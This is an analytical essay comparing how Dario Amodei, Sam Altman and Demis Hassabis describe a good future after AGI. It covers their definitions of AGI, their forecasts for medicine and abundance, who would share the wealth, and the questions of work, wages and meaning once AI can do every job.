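# What the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind say a good future after AGI would be

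## The three leaders and the texts in which they describe the future

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are among the leading developers of artificial intelligence, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that equal or surpass people at intellectual work. Their leaders, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, have each publicly described what life could be like after AGI if its arrival goes well. All three expect cures for diseases and great wealth. Amodei gives more attention than the other two to what people would do with their days and who would run things.

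Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and has a background in biology and neuroscience. Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in 2014 (Gizmodo). When Google combined DeepMind with its own Brain research team in 2023, it made Hassabis chief executive of the new unit, Google DeepMind. He held that post until 5 August 2026 and is now the unit's chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes the change as a shift from daily management towards AGI strategy and science. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations. Hassabis wrote in a statement that AGI felt "close at hand" (9to5Google, *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role*,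 2026).

### The texts

*Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), by Amodei, is by far the longest of the texts. In it he describes a world with advanced AI "if everything goes right". He mostly sets the dangers aside and asks what success would bring in five areas: physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and government, and work and meaning. He calls the results guesses, and says he included so much detail because a concrete picture helps discussion more than a hedged one.

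Altman's two main texts are blog posts. In *The Merge* (December 2017), he argued that people and machines had already begun to merge, and urged the world to start coordinating early because coordination is slow. *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) is calmer in tone. "The takeoff has started," he writes, though living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable". Near the end he says that for the outcome to be good, developers must solve alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want from them, and then access must become cheap and widespread. Axios' *Shield your eyes* (2025) lists another of his posts, *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024), alongside Amodei's essay as "utopian manifestos".

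Hassabis described the future mostly in interviews. His phrase "radical abundance" comes from a conversation with WIRED that Fortune (2025) reported. It refers to a world in which AI-driven science has made energy, materials and medicine plentiful. Interviews leave little room to develop an argument, and editors shorten them.

In July 2026 Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay that is mostly a policy proposal. He wants the United States to set up a standards body, funded by industry and overseen by the federal government, that would test the most capable models before release and could coordinate a slowdown if the danger warranted one. By October OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were pushing to launch such a body around the turn of the year, according to 虎嗅网's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), but they still disagreed over whether it should run the tests itself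 or leave them to third parties. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reported that Hassabis had spent months briefing the US administration and rival labs before he published. The essay reads as if it were written for them, and it describes the good future in only a few sentences at the start and a few more at the end.

| Text | Date | Words | Form and purpose | Period |
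| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman, *The Merge* | December 2017 | about 700 | Blog post urging readers to take the joining of humans and machines seriously | Open-ended; he cites other people's guesses of 2025 to 2075 |
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | October 2024 | 14,700 | Essay on what success would look like | The 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives |
| Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* | June 2025 | about 1,700 | Blog post presenting fast change as gradual and bearable | Mainly 2025 to 2035 |
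| Hassabis, *A Framework for Frontier AI* | July 2026 | about 1,400 | Essay proposing tests for frontier models | From the last years before AGI onwards, without dates |

The periods are hard to compare. Amodei's starts only when the technology exists. He thought this could happen as early as 2026 but declined to argue the point, so no calendar date by itself can prove him wrong. Altman gives calendar years, with systems that produce "novel insights" in 2026 and perhaps robots that do real-world tasks in 2027. Hassabis is vague in his essay and bolder in conversation. *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025) reports his claim that people could start colonising the galaxy in 2030.

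### AGI, powerful AI and superintelligence

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". In February 2026 he proposed a strict test of this: give an AI only scientific knowledge from before 1901, and see whether it can work out what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Even by that standard, he now expects AGI sooner than he used to. He once said it was five to ten years away, then three to five at the start of 2026, and two to three by October, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese account of his interview with the Wall Street Journal.

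Other people define AGI differently. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points to an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defines AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. A system could plausibly meet that condition and fail the Einstein test. According to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, Altman said in mid-2026 that AGI was very near and that GPT-5.6 was close to the threshold. Because definitions of AGI differ, he and Hassabis were not necessarily forecasting the same thing.

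Amodei dislikes the term, which he finds imprecise and full of hype, and he writes "powerful AI" instead. He gives it these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, enough to prove unsolved theorems or write extremely good novels.
- It can use everything a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet.
- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and carries them out alone, asking for clarification when it needs to.
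- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or together on one, as human colleagues do.

Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Hassabis's definition describes one mind, whereas Amodei's describes something closer to a national workforce, and much of his forecast depends on how many AIs there are and how fast they work. A single AGI that thought at human speed and was very expensive to run would meet Hassabis's definition, but its arrival would not begin the period that Amodei's forecast covers.

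Superintelligence, Altman's usual word in 2025, means AI well beyond the best humans at nearly everything. He does not define it in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he writes that nobody yet knows how far past human level AI can go. Powerful AI, as Amodei describes it, already beats the best people at most mental work, so there is no clear line between the two terms. The two men differ more on what they think extra intelligence can achieve. Amodei expects it to run into limits such as the time a cell culture takes to grow, and he rejects "the Singularity", by which he means a transformation of the world within seconds or days. Altman keeps the word but uses it for a more gradual change. In 2017 he suggested that people had stopped using "singularity" partly because it implied a single moment, and in 2025 he used it in the title *The Gentle Singularity*.

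### Welfare, meaning and agency

A hypothetical woman of ninety has the body of a forty-year-old. She is never in pain, her flat is warm, the food is excellent, and she feels cheerful on most days. A software system chooses her meals, appointments and company, and she can't overrule it or vote on how it works. Nobody needs anything from her, and she no longer thinks that anything she does matters.

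Her welfare is high. Welfare here means how well a life goes for the person living it, including health, length of life, comfort and the quality of experience. But she lacks meaning, the sense that one's activities and relationships matter. She also lacks personal agency, the power to direct one's own life, and collective agency, the power to help direct one's society. Some philosophers would count meaning and self-direction as part of welfare and say that her life is going badly. Keeping the terms separate makes it easier to see what a given promise includes. A cure for cancer or cheap clean energy, for example, would greatly help most people alive today but wouldn't give her meaning or agency.

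Amodei and Hassabis both make roughly the same distinction between solving practical problems and finding meaning. Amodei opens his last section by supposing that disease, poverty and tyranny are gone, then asks how people will find meaning "with AIs doing everything". Hassabis writes that even after the technical problems are solved, society will still have to decide what "meaning and purpose" will be, and that technologists should not decide it alone. Altman started from agency instead. In *The Merge*, he complained that phones already "tell us what to do when".

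### Why Amodei seldom writes about the benefits

Amodei begins by explaining why he and Anthropic had said so little about the upside until then. He gives four reasons.

One reason is that he thinks market forces will deliver many of the benefits whatever he writes, while the risks depend on what people do, so effort spent on risks changes more. Another is that he fears sounding like propaganda, because a company that praises its own technology can seem to be distracting the public from the harm. He adds that it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time promoting your own investments. He also dislikes the grandiosity of AI leaders who discuss the future like "a prophet leading their people to salvation".

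Amodei's remaining reason is to avoid what he calls "sci-fi" baggage, such as uploaded minds and space exploration. He objects that this imagery brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable and puts most people off, though he does not say such things are impossible. Altman and Hassabis both use it. Altman suggests that by 2035 space colonisation might begin or "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces" might appear, and Hassabis describes people colonising the galaxy.

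Amodei wrote 14,700 words about the benefits, even though he thinks most of them will come anyway, because in his view fear is not enough to make people cooperate and they need something to fight for. *Principles for a New Utopianism* (Cave, 2026) similarly argues that avoiding catastrophe is too small an aim and that societies have to decide which transformations they want. Cave is a Cambridge academic, but the DeepMind Institute, which belongs to Google DeepMind, published the essay. Amodei returned to the dangers in his next long essay, in January 2026, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called a sequel.

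### The criticism from commercial interest

All these texts come from people whose companies gain if readers believe them. The AI Now Institute argues that the claim that AGI is close is central to the industry's "sales pitch for investment", and that AGI has become a goal so large that it excuses any harm done in pursuing it. The institute cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed the climate damage from data centres, arguing that people will not organise themselves to fix the climate but AGI might. Axios wrote in 2025 that an industry that needs hundreds of billions of dollars may have "no choice but to promise paradise".

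The leaders face real pressure and talk about it. Altman said in September 2026 that safety, not business pressure, must set OpenAI's pace, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). A month later, he told employees that the company must not lose ground to competitors, according to 虎嗅网's account of a leaked staff meeting. Hassabis depends on his employer, Google, for computing power, and TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (April 2025) argues that this gives Google leverage over him. When he joined Google, he obtained a pledge that DeepMind's AI would never be used for military purposes, but that pledge no longer stands.

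*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) makes the most careful version of the case, based on a close reading of Amodei's essay and Altman's *The Intelligence Age*. Barkett finds the same moves in both. Each writer says he is not a prophet but prophesies anyway, presents AGI as the next step of history, admits risks without changing his vision of the future, and makes his firm seem indispensable without mentioning that it sells something. Barkett's main example is Amodei's four reasons, which Barkett argues don't narrow the claims that follow them as an ordinary hedge would.

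That last point seems too strong, because Amodei does set limits. He is "very skeptical" that a century of progress in biology could happen in one year, he places mind uploading outside the period he describes, and he admits that his ideas about government may be "unrealistically utopian". Barkett's point about inevitability is better supported. Amodei's argument from leverage assumes that the technology and many of its benefits will come regardless, and Altman wrote in 2017 that the merge "probably cannot be stopped". The point about inevitability applies less well to Hassabis, whom Barkett did not study, since he insists that "the future is not yet written" and proposes a body that could slow development.

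Some critics discount the leaders' warnings as well as their promises. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues that the warnings also serve as marketing, and the AI Now Institute holds that talk of extinction makes the product look powerful. Perhaps it does, but if praise and alarm both count as marketing, nothing these men say about AGI's importance could be evidence of anything else, and readers cannot use the theory to decide which of their claims are true.

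The usual reply is that an interested party can still be right, and Barkett concedes this: "The point is not that Altman and Amodei are wrong". Pethokoukis (2025), in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" but still takes his post seriously and checks its timeline against economic data, business adoption and financial markets. In June 2025, he found no sign of such rapid change in any of them. Readers can repeat this check for each later year that Altman named.

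An author's interest matters more when readers have to take more on trust. Amodei gives premises for his forecast about biology, such as that a small number of researchers make most of the important discoveries, and biologists can dispute these without considering his position at Anthropic. Altman supports his claim that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s with little more than a sketch of robots building robots, so his interest matters more. Interest can also shape what an author leaves out, which readers can't detect by checking the stated premises. Barkett notes that both essays present people in poor countries as those whom AI will rescue, and that neither gives them any part in deciding what to build.

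## Health, long life and plenty

Amodei has the broadest idea of welfare of the three, counting cured diseases, longer lives, higher incomes and how people feel from hour to hour. Hassabis talks mainly about curing diseases and ending shortages of energy, water and materials. Altman expects "enormous" gains to quality of life but names few of them, beyond predicting that "we'll all get better stuff". All three expect most of the gains to come from faster science, so a lot depends on how much extra intelligence can speed science up, which only Amodei tries to estimate.

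### How Amodei fits a century of progress into a decade

In economics, an input's marginal return is the extra output from adding a little more of it while the other inputs stay fixed. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Amodei applies this idea to intelligence, asking what else limits a task once intelligence is plentiful. He names five factors.

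- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones finish.
- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have many theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them. Cleverer physicists would have the same problem.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even a vast increase in computing power lets people predict only slightly further ahead.
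- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments slow things down. He thinks regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

He expects AI to find ways around most of these limits over time, though not around physical laws. For instance, it might design experiments on cells that replace slower ones on live animals.

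Amodei imagines AI as a biologist who runs the laboratory, rather than one who only analyses other people's data. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. Most of them are tools, such as CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and new kinds of microscope. If AI raised the rate tenfold, five to ten years would produce as many of these discoveries as human biologists would make in 50 to 100 years. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century".

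The tenfold figure is a guess, but he gives reasons for it. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Some discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. Many also began as cheap projects that nobody expected much from. The point about repeat discoverers seems weak, since one big success brings a scientist more money and better students for the next. The CRISPR example is stronger, because for much of that time biologists seem to have lacked only the idea.

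Making big discoveries ten times faster also would not necessarily make overall progress ten times faster. Suppose these discoveries drive half of all progress and the other half continues at its present pace. Progress would then run at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times today's speed, so ten years would bring 55 years of progress rather than 100. Amodei gets the higher figure by assuming that the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries, and that AI speeds up routine work too.

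He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both need a speed-up of at least a hundredfold. The difference is that extra researchers can run more projects at once but can't make any one project shorter than its experiments. A treatment that needs four rounds of animal tests, each lasting six months and based on the results of the last, takes two years to develop, whether one laboratory works on it or ten thousand do. After one year no laboratory would have a treatment, but after ten years the ten thousand laboratories could have finished 50,000 such projects.

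Clinical trials add further delay, which Amodei blames only partly on bureaucracy. He argues that most new drugs barely work, and researchers need a very large trial to detect a small benefit. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works five times as well needs about one twenty-fifth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he allows about a year for a drug that works very well. But a large effect doesn't help much when the disease progresses slowly. Researchers testing a drug against ageing have to wait for people to age, unless they find biological measurements that reliably show how fast ageing is happening. Amodei suspects the field needs such measurements more than anything else.

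### What he expects for bodies and minds

Amodei expects the following within five to ten years of powerful AI. He also predicts "biological freedom", people's control over their own bodies.

| Area | Forecast | What might remain difficult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infectious disease | Prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving strains in hospitals |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases down by 95% or more | Some rare cancers |
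| Genetic disease | Prevention by embryo screening, and cures for most living patients | Conditions that affect cells all over the body |
| Alzheimer's | Prevention | Damage that has already happened |
| Mental illness | Cures for most of it, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction | Psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities |
| Lifespan | From about 75 years to 150 | Proof, which would take longer than the period itself |
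| Everyday experience | Less anger, anxiety and drowsiness, and more moments of joy, insight and peace | Side effects, which are common in today's drugs |

He supports the cancer forecast by pointing out that death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that rate, they would fall by 87% in a century. A 95% cut would take about 148 years, so his forecast requires a somewhat faster decline than the one he cites.

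Amodei's argument about lifespan is weaker. He writes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century, so another doubling would be "on trend". But much of that rise came from preventing child deaths. If half of a population dies at 5 and the other half at 75, the average is 40, and preventing the early deaths raises it to 75 without any adult living longer. Reaching 150 would require slowing ageing. Amodei acknowledges that this would take different treatments but relies on the trend anyway. He also mentions drugs that lengthen rats' maximum lifespan by 25 to 50%, but the same gain would extend a 75-year human life to only 94 to 113 years.

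He expects mental health to improve through new drugs, tools that measure and stimulate individual neurons, theories of the brain that borrow from AI, and behavioural support such as an "AI coach". He admits that he is not an expert in psychiatric disease. His forecast about everyday experience goes beyond medicine, because healthy people's lives would feel better too. People who feel cheerful on most days already have much of what he forecasts.

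### Energy, intelligence and root-node problems

Altman names two limits on progress, compared with Amodei's five. He writes that intelligence and energy, or "ideas, and the ability to make ideas happen", have long been the main limits, and that both will become abundant in the 2030s. With these and good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else". He imagines that people will build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and that these robots will then mine, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, chip plants and data centres. Intelligence would eventually cost little more than the electricity it uses.

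Altman's argument leaves out some of the limits on Amodei's list. Free electricity and a brilliant director don't make a laboratory's cell cultures grow faster. Altman does suggest that AI might do a decade's research in a year or even a month, but he is discussing AI research, much of which happens on computers. Good governance has to deal with everything that Amodei calls constraints from humans, but Altman mentions it only in brackets.

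Hassabis starts from what he calls "root node" problems, scientific problems whose solutions open whole new branches of knowledge (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*). His main example is protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. An average protein could take roughly 10^300 shapes, too many to check one by one. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned which shapes were plausible from about 150,000 known structures, then predicted the structures of 200 million proteins. Hassabis looks for other problems that have a huge number of possible answers, enough data or a good simulator, and a clear measure of success. He includes fusion energy, materials design and fundamental mathematics in this group.

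Hassabis expects radical abundance if enough of these problems are solved. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he said that fusion, better batteries and superconductors would bring the cost of energy down to "basically zero". Desalination plants could then supply fresh water anywhere, and cheap rocket fuel made from seawater would make asteroid mining possible, though he thought that could take decades to build. The price of energy would probably not fall so far. Even if fuel were free, somebody would have to pay for the reactors, cables and desalination plants.

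### Who would get the new wealth

Hassabis argues that abundance should reduce inequality. He told Perrigo that when resources are limited, one person can eventually gain only at another's expense, and that this is a major source of conflict and inequality. Perrigo objected that some people would still control the wealth, that others could make fortunes from asteroids, and that land is finite. Hassabis agreed that people would probably still want power and that politics would have to deal with it, but said abundance would at least remove one large cause of conflict.

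He has a point, since two countries with cheap desalination have less reason to fight over a river. But the world economy already isn't zero-sum. It has grown enormously, yet Amodei puts income per head at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and he notes that many existing treatments still haven't reached everyone who needs them. More wealth makes sharing easier but doesn't ensure that it happens, and it doesn't create more land in the places where many people want to live.

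In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis said it was "obviously not correct" for only a few people, companies or nations to benefit. His most concrete proposal for sharing the benefits concerns medicine. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that uses AI to design drugs. If it can cut the cost of finding a drug from billions of dollars to millions, he hopes to use profits from treating diseases of rich countries to find cures for diseases of poor ones. DeepMind set a precedent by giving away the predictions of AlphaFold, which researchers in 190 countries use. But the plan depends on the goodwill of one company and its owner, and it doesn't address incomes. Hassabis told Perrigo that he hadn't spent much time on redistribution, and in his July 2026 essay he was still asking which economic models would help everyone thrive.

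Altman wants access to superintelligence to be cheap, widespread and "not too concentrated" in any person, company or country. He also says the world will get richer so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before, but he doesn't say which ones. Cheap AI would help anyone with a phone and a good idea, but treating a child with malaria also requires someone to make and deliver the medicine.

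Amodei is less confident about delivering cures than about inventing them, because corruption and weak institutions get in the way and some people will refuse treatment. He still thinks perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, and he favours methods that need little organisation, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine. He writes that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest. Within rich countries, he trusts markets to lower prices and voters to demand access, but he admits that wealth inequality is harder to solve.

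Amodei's "dream scenario" for poor countries is economic growth of 20% a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. Several East Asian economies sustained growth of about 10% for periods late in the 20th century. Amodei says that 20% growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in five to ten years. Starting from $2,000, income per head would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so only the ten-year figure comes close to China's roughly $13,000. He also says that much of the rest of the developing world would pass today's US level, but after ten years only countries that start above about $12,000 would do so. Population growth would also slow the rise in income per head.

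### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Altman wrote in 2025 that 2026 would probably bring systems that could "figure out novel insights". This happened in mathematics, where AI systems proved major theorems that year. Hassabis told Perrigo in April 2025 that AI would soon solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famously hard mathematical questions. He thought coming up with an equally interesting conjecture was harder.

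Medicine faces nearly all the delays on Amodei's list, while mathematics avoids most of them because a proof needs no cell cultures, patients or permits. Hassabis was impatient for medical progress when he spoke at Stanford, and McDowell recorded him saying that the field should stop talking about curing cancer hypothetically and "actually cure cancer". He thought there should be 20 AlphaFolds by now.

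As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, and the FDA should decide on it in early 2027. In two large trials, about 70% of patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% of those on a placebo. AJMC (2026) reported that between a quarter and a third of patients on the drug reached complete clearance on the standard severity score. Nimbus, the company that discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics simulations, and its head of research rejects the phrase "first AI-approved drug". The compound dates from 2020, so if the FDA approves it in early 2027, the process will have taken about seven years.

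Rentosertib, a pill for a disease that scars the lungs, fits the label better, because generative AI produced both the molecule and the idea of which protein to block. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on the placebo, according to the AIAIAI.FYI tracker. A trial with about 320 patients started in September 2026. Each patient takes the drug or a placebo for a year, and the main results are due in October 2029. This stage alone is due to take about three years, whereas Amodei allows about one year for the whole process.

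Most drug candidates fail in human trials. By the FDA's figures, about 70% pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25 to 30% the third, so only 6 or 7 in 100 pass all three. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI-discovered drugs have done better than others in the first phase, which mainly tests safety, but may not keep that lead. One high-profile candidate, for the nerve disease ALS, got no further than an early trial.

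Isomorphic Labs hasn't reached that stage. In February 2026 it hoped to start clinical trials by the end of the year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*). On 17 November Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and good preclinical results, from before any tests on people. A week later, WATTBA's *Nobelprijswinnaar Hassabis wil met AI alle ziektes uitbannen* (2026) noted that the company had not yet begun its first human test.

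These results don't refute Amodei's forecast, because his five to ten years begin only when powerful AI arrives, and weaker systems designed the drugs now in trials. *The Adolescence of Technology* keeps his 2024 definition of powerful AI, so the starting point hasn't changed. But better AI would speed up the search for a molecule more than it would shorten a year of treatment, and his forecast depends on both becoming faster.

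Hassabis told the Stanford audience that, given a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, perhaps ten years later than it will now arrive. In the meantime, he said, specialised systems like AlphaFold would have produced cures. If he is right, much of the medical benefit doesn't depend on reaching AGI soon.

### AI systems and animals

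All these forecasts are about human welfare. Amodei's also involves millions of AI copies at work. If such systems could suffer or flourish, they might have what philosophers call moral standing, meaning that their welfare would matter for its own sake too.

Hassabis doubts that today's systems are conscious, and he thinks a machine can be intelligent without being conscious. In the conversation McDowell published, he therefore proposed two steps. Developers should first build AGI purely as a tool and use it to help define consciousness rigorously. Society could then decide whether to cross a "second Rubicon" and make entities that at least seem conscious. But developers would have to build the tool before they had the definition, and until they had it, they couldn't be sure the tool wasn't already conscious.

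Altman comes closest to discussing the welfare of AI systems in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he writes that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and "don't care very much about machines". He presents this as a lasting human advantage over AI. His claim is about what people feel, and it leaves open whether they would be right to feel that way about a conscious machine. Amodei doesn't discuss AI welfare in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay is about the benefits to people, so leaving the question out doesn't dismiss it, but the question would be a very large one if his "country of geniuses" existed.

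In his essay, Amodei discusses animals only as means or obstacles to human ends. He suggests wiping out mosquitoes to stop disease, recommends lab-grown meat because factory farming produces so much carbon, and hopes to replace some animal experiments because they are slow. Neither *The Gentle Singularity* nor Hassabis's July 2026 essay mentions animals. Lab-grown meat and cell experiments could spare many animals, whatever the reason for adopting them. Until the replacements exist, though, a tenfold increase in biological discovery could require far more animal experiments, and Amodei doesn't count that as a drawback.

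## Work and meaning when AI can do every job

In the section of *Machines of Loving Grace* on work, Amodei asks how people will make a living and find meaning. He thinks these questions are harder than the others in the essay, because societies tend to work out the answers slowly and without a plan. He suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting and its rituals was meaningless, and might not have understood what anyone could usefully do in a mechanised society. He keeps the discussion short because he has no clear answers.

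### Being outdone and being unneeded

Amodei argues against the idea that a task becomes meaningless once an AI could do it better. He makes four points:

1. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and it doesn't seem to bother them much.
2. People enjoy plenty of activities that have no economic value. Amodei plays video games, swims and talks to friends, and he might spend a day trying to bike up a mountain faster without caring that someone else is much better at it.
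3. Meaning comes mostly from relationships, not from economic labour.
4. People who want accomplishment or competition can still spend years on something very difficult, as they do now when they found companies or try to become Hollywood actors.

He concludes that it doesn't matter very much if an AI could do the task better, or if nobody pays for it.

People might mind being unneeded, even though most don't mind being outperformed. A village doctor knows that better doctors exist, but her patients still need her because those doctors are busy elsewhere. If millions of copies of a better doctor were available at any hour for almost nothing, she would be just as skilled, but her patients would lose nothing if she stopped working. Amodei partly recognizes this, noting that people today can still contribute and may get meaning from the economic value they produce. But people may accept being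 outperformed today partly because even the less skilled are useful.

His examples of founders and actors have the same problem, because founders hope for customers and actors hope for an audience. The bike ride is a better example, since nobody else ever depended on it.

The point about relationships seems the strongest. A boy who wants his father to watch him play football doesn't want a better-informed spectator instead. But friends and relatives also help each other, and AI could take over some of that help. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei writes that his sister, who had medical problems during a pregnancy, found Claude's bedside manner better than her care providers'. If people go to AI for advice and comfort, they may love their friends as much as ever but have fewer ways to help them.

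In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world where technology can do every practical task. He calls the loss of paid jobs "shallow redundancy", and thinks a culture that taught people to enjoy leisure could cope with it. "Deep redundancy" affects leisure too, because much of what people do in their free time also has a practical purpose. Someone who jogs to stay fit could take a drug with the same effect, and someone who enjoys choosing furniture could let a machine choose pieces she would like more.

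Bostrom still thinks these lives could be very good. Pleasure and rich experience don't need a practical purpose, and people can set goals that require their own effort, like a climber who refuses a helicopter. Other goals come from tradition and other people. If a dying man asks his daughter to sing at his funeral, no machine can do it for her. This supports a narrower version of Amodei's conclusion, that people keep a purpose wherever a human, or one particular person, has to do the task.

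In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls purpose "a matter of attitude". He says people can find it in projects and stories they love, but that society first has to break the link between economic value and self-worth, and might handle this badly. For the doctor, that would mean no longer minding that she isn't useful. She would lose something by changing in this way, because wanting to be useful to others is usually a good trait.

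### How comparative advantage protects wages, and when it stops

Amodei finds the economic question harder than the question of meaning. Part of his answer relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI system and a person can each produce the following in an hour:

| | Designs | Repairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
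| AI system | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 |

If an hour of the AI's time costs $200, its designs cost $2 each and its repairs cost $20 each. The person could earn at most $2 an hour from designs but up to $20 from repairs, even though the AI is ten times faster at repairs too. If she charges $15 a repair, she earns more than she would as a designer, and her customer pays $5 less than the AI would cost.

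Now suppose the AI's price falls to $2 an hour. Its repairs then cost 20 cents each, so nobody will pay her more than that for one. She still has a comparative advantage in repairs. But if it costs 30 cents to tell her what to do and check the result, nobody would hire her even if she worked for free. Amodei makes the same argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*. If AIs are thousands of times more productive than people, he writes, tiny transaction costs could make trade with humans not worth it, and wages could be very low. Low wages would matter less if everything else became equally cheap. Designs might become that cheap, but food and housing might not, because they also require land.

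In 2024 Amodei thought comparative advantage might protect people's work until slightly after powerful AI arrived. While AI does 90% of a job, a worker can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, and he expected people to keep an advantage in physical work for a significant time. By January 2026 he was more pessimistic. He pointed out that 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and that when machines took over farming, people moved to factories and later to offices. He would bet "pretty strongly" against the same thing happening with AI, for several reasons:

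- AI is improving too fast for people to retrain.
- It covers most mental skills at once, so it will also be good at whatever new jobs appear.
- Developers find each model's weaknesses and train the next one to fix them, so the part of a job left for people keeps shrinking.
- It seems to be moving from the bottom of the ability ladder to the top, and it is harder to change someone's general ability than to teach a new trade.

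Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He now thinks physical jobs will be safe for only a little longer, because AI will speed up the development of robots.

### What might replace wages

In the long run, Amodei expects AI to become so cheap and capable that the current economic system "will no longer make sense". He thinks nobody has done a good job of imagining what should replace it, but in 2024 he suggested some possibilities:

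- A large universal basic income, meaning a regular payment to everyone. He suspects this would be only a small part of the solution.
- A capitalist economy of AI systems, which would give people resources according to what the systems think it makes sense to reward. Their judgement would ultimately derive from human values.
- An economy that runs on "Whuffie points", a currency based on reputation from a novel by Cory Doctorow.
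- Human work that remains valuable in some way that the usual economic models don't predict.

In 2026 he also proposed progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies, and more giving by the wealthy. He suggested that companies that had become very rich might keep paying employees who no longer produced anything of value. He sees these measures as ways to gain time.

A basic income would support the village doctor, but it wouldn't make anyone need her work. The economy of AI systems would at least let her earn something, but the AI systems would set the rewards and nobody would need the work she did to earn them. She would also have little bargaining power if the payments stopped, because nobody would depend on her labour.

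### Altman's "fake jobs"

Altman also expects "whole classes of jobs going away", but he thinks people will find new things to do and to want, as they did after the industrial revolution. He says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think today's jobs were fake, just games for people who already have plenty of food. He hopes the jobs of a thousand years from now will look "very fake" to us, and he has no doubt that the people doing them will find them important and satisfying.

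The farmer's mistake is a good reason not to trust our sense of which future jobs would be pointless, but not a reason to expect those jobs to exist. Employers pay for office work that would baffle the farmer because they want the results, and until recently only people could produce them. If AI can do every job, it can do the new ones too, unless the customer wants a person.

Altman's other argument, that people care about each other and not much about machines, could explain why a customer would choose a person over a machine. *What will remain for people to do*, a paper about paid work after AI becomes more productive than people at everything, similarly argues that people may prefer some tasks not to be automated. It adds that people will want a human's moral judgement for some decisions. For example, a defendant might want a human judge even if an AI made fewer mistakes.

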